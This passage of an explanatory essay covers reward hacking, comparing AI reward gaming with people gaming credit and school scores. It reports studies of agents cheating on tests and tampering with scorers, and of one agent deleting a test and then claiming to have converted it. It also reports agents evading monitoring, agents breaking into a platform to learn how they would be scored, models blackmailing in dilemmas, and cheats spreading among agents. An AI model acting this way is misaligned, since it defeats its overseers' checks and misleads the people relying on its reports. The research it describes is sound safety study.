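When the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, the larger the error, the less the model has to change to exploit it. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than that model. The proof also covers a penalty on the situations a model gets into, which Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to penalising its actions. If the errors have a light tail and are unrelated to the true value, relaxing the penalty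 can make the model arbitrarily useful, provided there is no upper limit on how useful an answer can be.

So far there is little evidence that reward models have this flaw. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also used an automated search to find strings that one of the models overrated. A language model that used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 from the original model. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by setting a maximum reward, as a pass-or-fail test does. One rare error then can't outweigh everything else, though a model can still cheat on the test.

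### Reward models that favour length and format

Reward models can fail in the same way as the school that counted books. Wang and colleagues write that language models learn to exaggerate features such as length, flattery, politeness and formatting because these are easier to produce than good reasoning.

Suppose human raters care only about how informative an answer is. The reward model has two rough guides to this, its own reading of the content and the answer's length. Each equals informativeness plus an independent error, and informativeness and both errors have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction is then

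(content reading + length)/3,

which has a mean squared error of 0.33. On answers that nobody has trained a model to improve, length deserves as much weight as content. But a model that trains on this score can raise it by one point just by adding three units of padding.

A *causal reward model* is designed to score only the things that make an answer better. In the example, it would ignore length and use half the content reading. Its error on ordinary answers is 0.5, so it predicts ratings less accurately, but padding an answer no longer raises its score. The school faced the same tradeoff when it dropped books from its score.

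An AI developer can learn which features are causes much more easily than a school, which would have to run a trial on each year's intake. The developer can take an answer, pad it with empty sentences and train the reward model to score both versions equally. It can also remove an important fact, keep the length the same and label the result as worse. Each pair is an experiment that changes only one feature, and a computer can produce thousands of pairs in a day.

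The developer still has to think of the features to vary. A reward model that has learned to ignore padding may go on favouring bullet points or a confident tone. Some features that do cause an answer to be better, such as sound reasoning, are also easy to fake. Wang and colleagues describe models that guess an answer and then make up reasoning to support it. A reward model given only the text can't always distinguish made-up reasoning from sound reasoning, so the developer has to verify the reasoning, as a lender has to verify income.

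### Training on the test

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a teacher gets students to study by grading homework as well as a test. Developers can also add measures to a reward, and in Wang and Huang's model this shifts effort towards the added measures. But once a measure is used in training, the developer can no longer use it as an independent check.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. One of the company's safety tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI behaved well.

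| What the model trained on | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and good reasons for it | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

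Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but didn't reduce it on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

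The last row of the table is more encouraging. In those training examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. This is quite unlike the test, yet the model did as well on the test and better on an older version of the audit. A student who does well on questions that nobody drilled has probably learned the subject, and the same is probably true of the model. The result also depended on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice before training to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases.

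Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples rather than to earn a reward, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they trained with a reward on the same kinds of dilemma. Like the number of books in a home, a measure stays informative as long as nobody optimises it, so a developer should leave some good measures out of training.

### Patches and hidden tests

Developers also try to stop cheating by closing each loophole they find and keeping some tests secret, but cheating is still common in some models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats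 its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

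The spread suggests that training on imperfect rewards doesn't always produce a lot of cheating. Even among one developer's models, the rate varies almost eightfold. The results don't show why, because the models differ in size, age and training. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them directly, but they could train on similar ones, as Anthropic did with its own test.

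The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

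Tests may also differ from everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

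Hiding the rule raises a different problem with models trained on a reward. A hidden lending rule can go wrong because applicants guess it badly, which causes the price of opacity. An agent with access to a computer may be able to look for the rule instead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

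Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When they knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too.

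Borrowers also copy successful friends, as earlier models of lending assumed, but they have no reason to try a trick they have seen fail. By contrast, most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no submissions before. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

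These agents seem to treat a teammate's cheat as an example of how to do the work, whether or not it was accepted, so they don't fit the model of a subject who calculates the best response to a rule. A developer that rejects a cheat may therefore also need to remove it from the records that other agents read. A lender, by contrast, would gain nothing by hiding its refusals and might do better to publicise them.

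### Where people and trained models differ

A loan applicant can change perhaps a few dozen facts that a lender records. An AI agent with access to a computer can also change the tests, logs and files that produce its score. Nobody can list everything that such an agent might do, whereas the designer of a credit score can list its features and estimate how hard each one is to change, as in Nairobi.

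Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly safe, because it takes skill to do great harm. A skilled agent with a slightly wrong reward may find an extreme outcome that the designer never thought to rule out. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward must contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A rater's choice between two answers adds at most one bit of information, so even the 100,000 comparisons in the scaling experiments could supply no more than 100,000 bits.

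The proof assumes that the reward never changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their result matters most for an agent that could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, whereas no single applicant could do comparable harm to a lender.

**The effort of searching.** The fraudster in Kenya needed 30 SIM cards to probe one lender. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had each of their reward models score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million answers. An error that affects one answer in a thousand will turn up many times in a search of that size. A lender can tolerate a loophole that few people will find, but an AI developer should assume that a model will find it during training.

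**One system or many people.** A school can correct for gaming that every family does equally, as with the 50 books. But if an AI model pads every answer by the same amount, every user gets a padded answer, even though the reward model can still rank the answers correctly. Such uniform gaming is harmless to a lender, who wants information about people, but it can be an AI developer's whole problem because the developer wants the behaviour itself.

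The theory of unequal manipulation costs also has no obvious counterpart in the training of a single model, because there is no qualified group to lose out when another group finds the reward easier to game. A correction reaches every copy of the model at once, whereas a lender has to wait for thousands of people to respond.

A designer in strategic classification can change the rule, and sometimes the prices, but must take people's aims and abilities as given, while an AI developer can change both in a model. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples made the model less inclined to misbehave without adding a rule against any particular trick. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results, but a bank would seriously wrong its customers by trying to make them less capable.

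**The right to object.** People like the qualified applicant at 603 and the student who takes golf lessons have an interest in how they are scored. If they receive reasons for a decision, they can contest it, and their complaints can show the designer where the score is wrong. An AI developer can keep a test secret from a model without denying any applicant an explanation, but has to find the errors in its reward without applicants to point them out.

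This difference limits how far lessons from training models apply to people. Close monitoring, secret tests and a penalty for any unusual behaviour may be sensible ways to train a model, but they would burden many loan and job applicants who had done nothing wrong.

### Models that exploit human regulations

The two cases overlap when a model's reward comes from rules that govern people. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules to study this. For 32, they took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. For another 20, they made up rules with planted loopholes. They made the last 20 by rewriting those invented rules as the laws of fictional worlds.

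A language model read the rules and how they scored outcomes, then proposed a plan in prose. A second model worked out which actions the plan involved and what score they would earn. The first model was trained on a reward based on that score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued. The instructions were to get a high score and did not mention loopholes.

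In one simulation, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model proposed buying a ticket to somewhere further away, which can cost less, and getting off at the connection. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop, and leaving any frequent-flyer number off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten restrictions that Liu and colleagues had removed from the rules.

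Across the real regulations, the model found strategies that matched 61 per cent of the missing fixes, and 91 per cent of its strategies matched at least one fix. Liu and colleagues gave the same number of attempts to three methods that didn't train the model.

| Method | Fixes matched, real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
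| Repeated attempts, with new rules added | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Training on the reward | 61% | 52% | 52% |

The comparison weakens the claim that training on a reward produces the behaviour. Without that training, the model found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations. Training added 7 or 8 percentage points on those regulations and gave no advantage over the best untrained method on the other two sets. The model may also have read about the real loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. There is some evidence, however, that training taught a more general skill. At its best, a model trained only on the real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on the other two sets than models trained on those sets.

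The usual defences had little effect. Making the penalties in the rules up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. In three high-stakes simulations, the model matched 70 per cent of the fixes with no defence and 57 per cent with the most effective one, which made its plans less varied. A KL penalty made little difference. It penalises plans that the untrained model would rarely propose, so a small effect is to be expected if that model already proposes many of the same plans.

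Adding rules didn't end the gaming either. Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five simulations. The highest scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and its later plans often reworded the same trick to comply with the latest rule. When the researchers asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. It often refused direct requests to find loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score.

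All of this happened in simulations, with AI models as both referee and judge. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of the 100 cases checked. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of damage to real institutions. They tested only openly available models, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

Without training a model, an applicant could ask a chatbot how to get the best result under a set of rules. They could receive a plan like the traveller's and search far more widely than they could alone. Regulators could run the same search before a rule takes effect. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, a model first found a gap that Congress had closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court had addressed in 2013. Gaps it found later matched reforms that were still only bills in 2026. Liu and colleagues caution that legal experts would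 have to check each supposed loophole before anyone acted on it.
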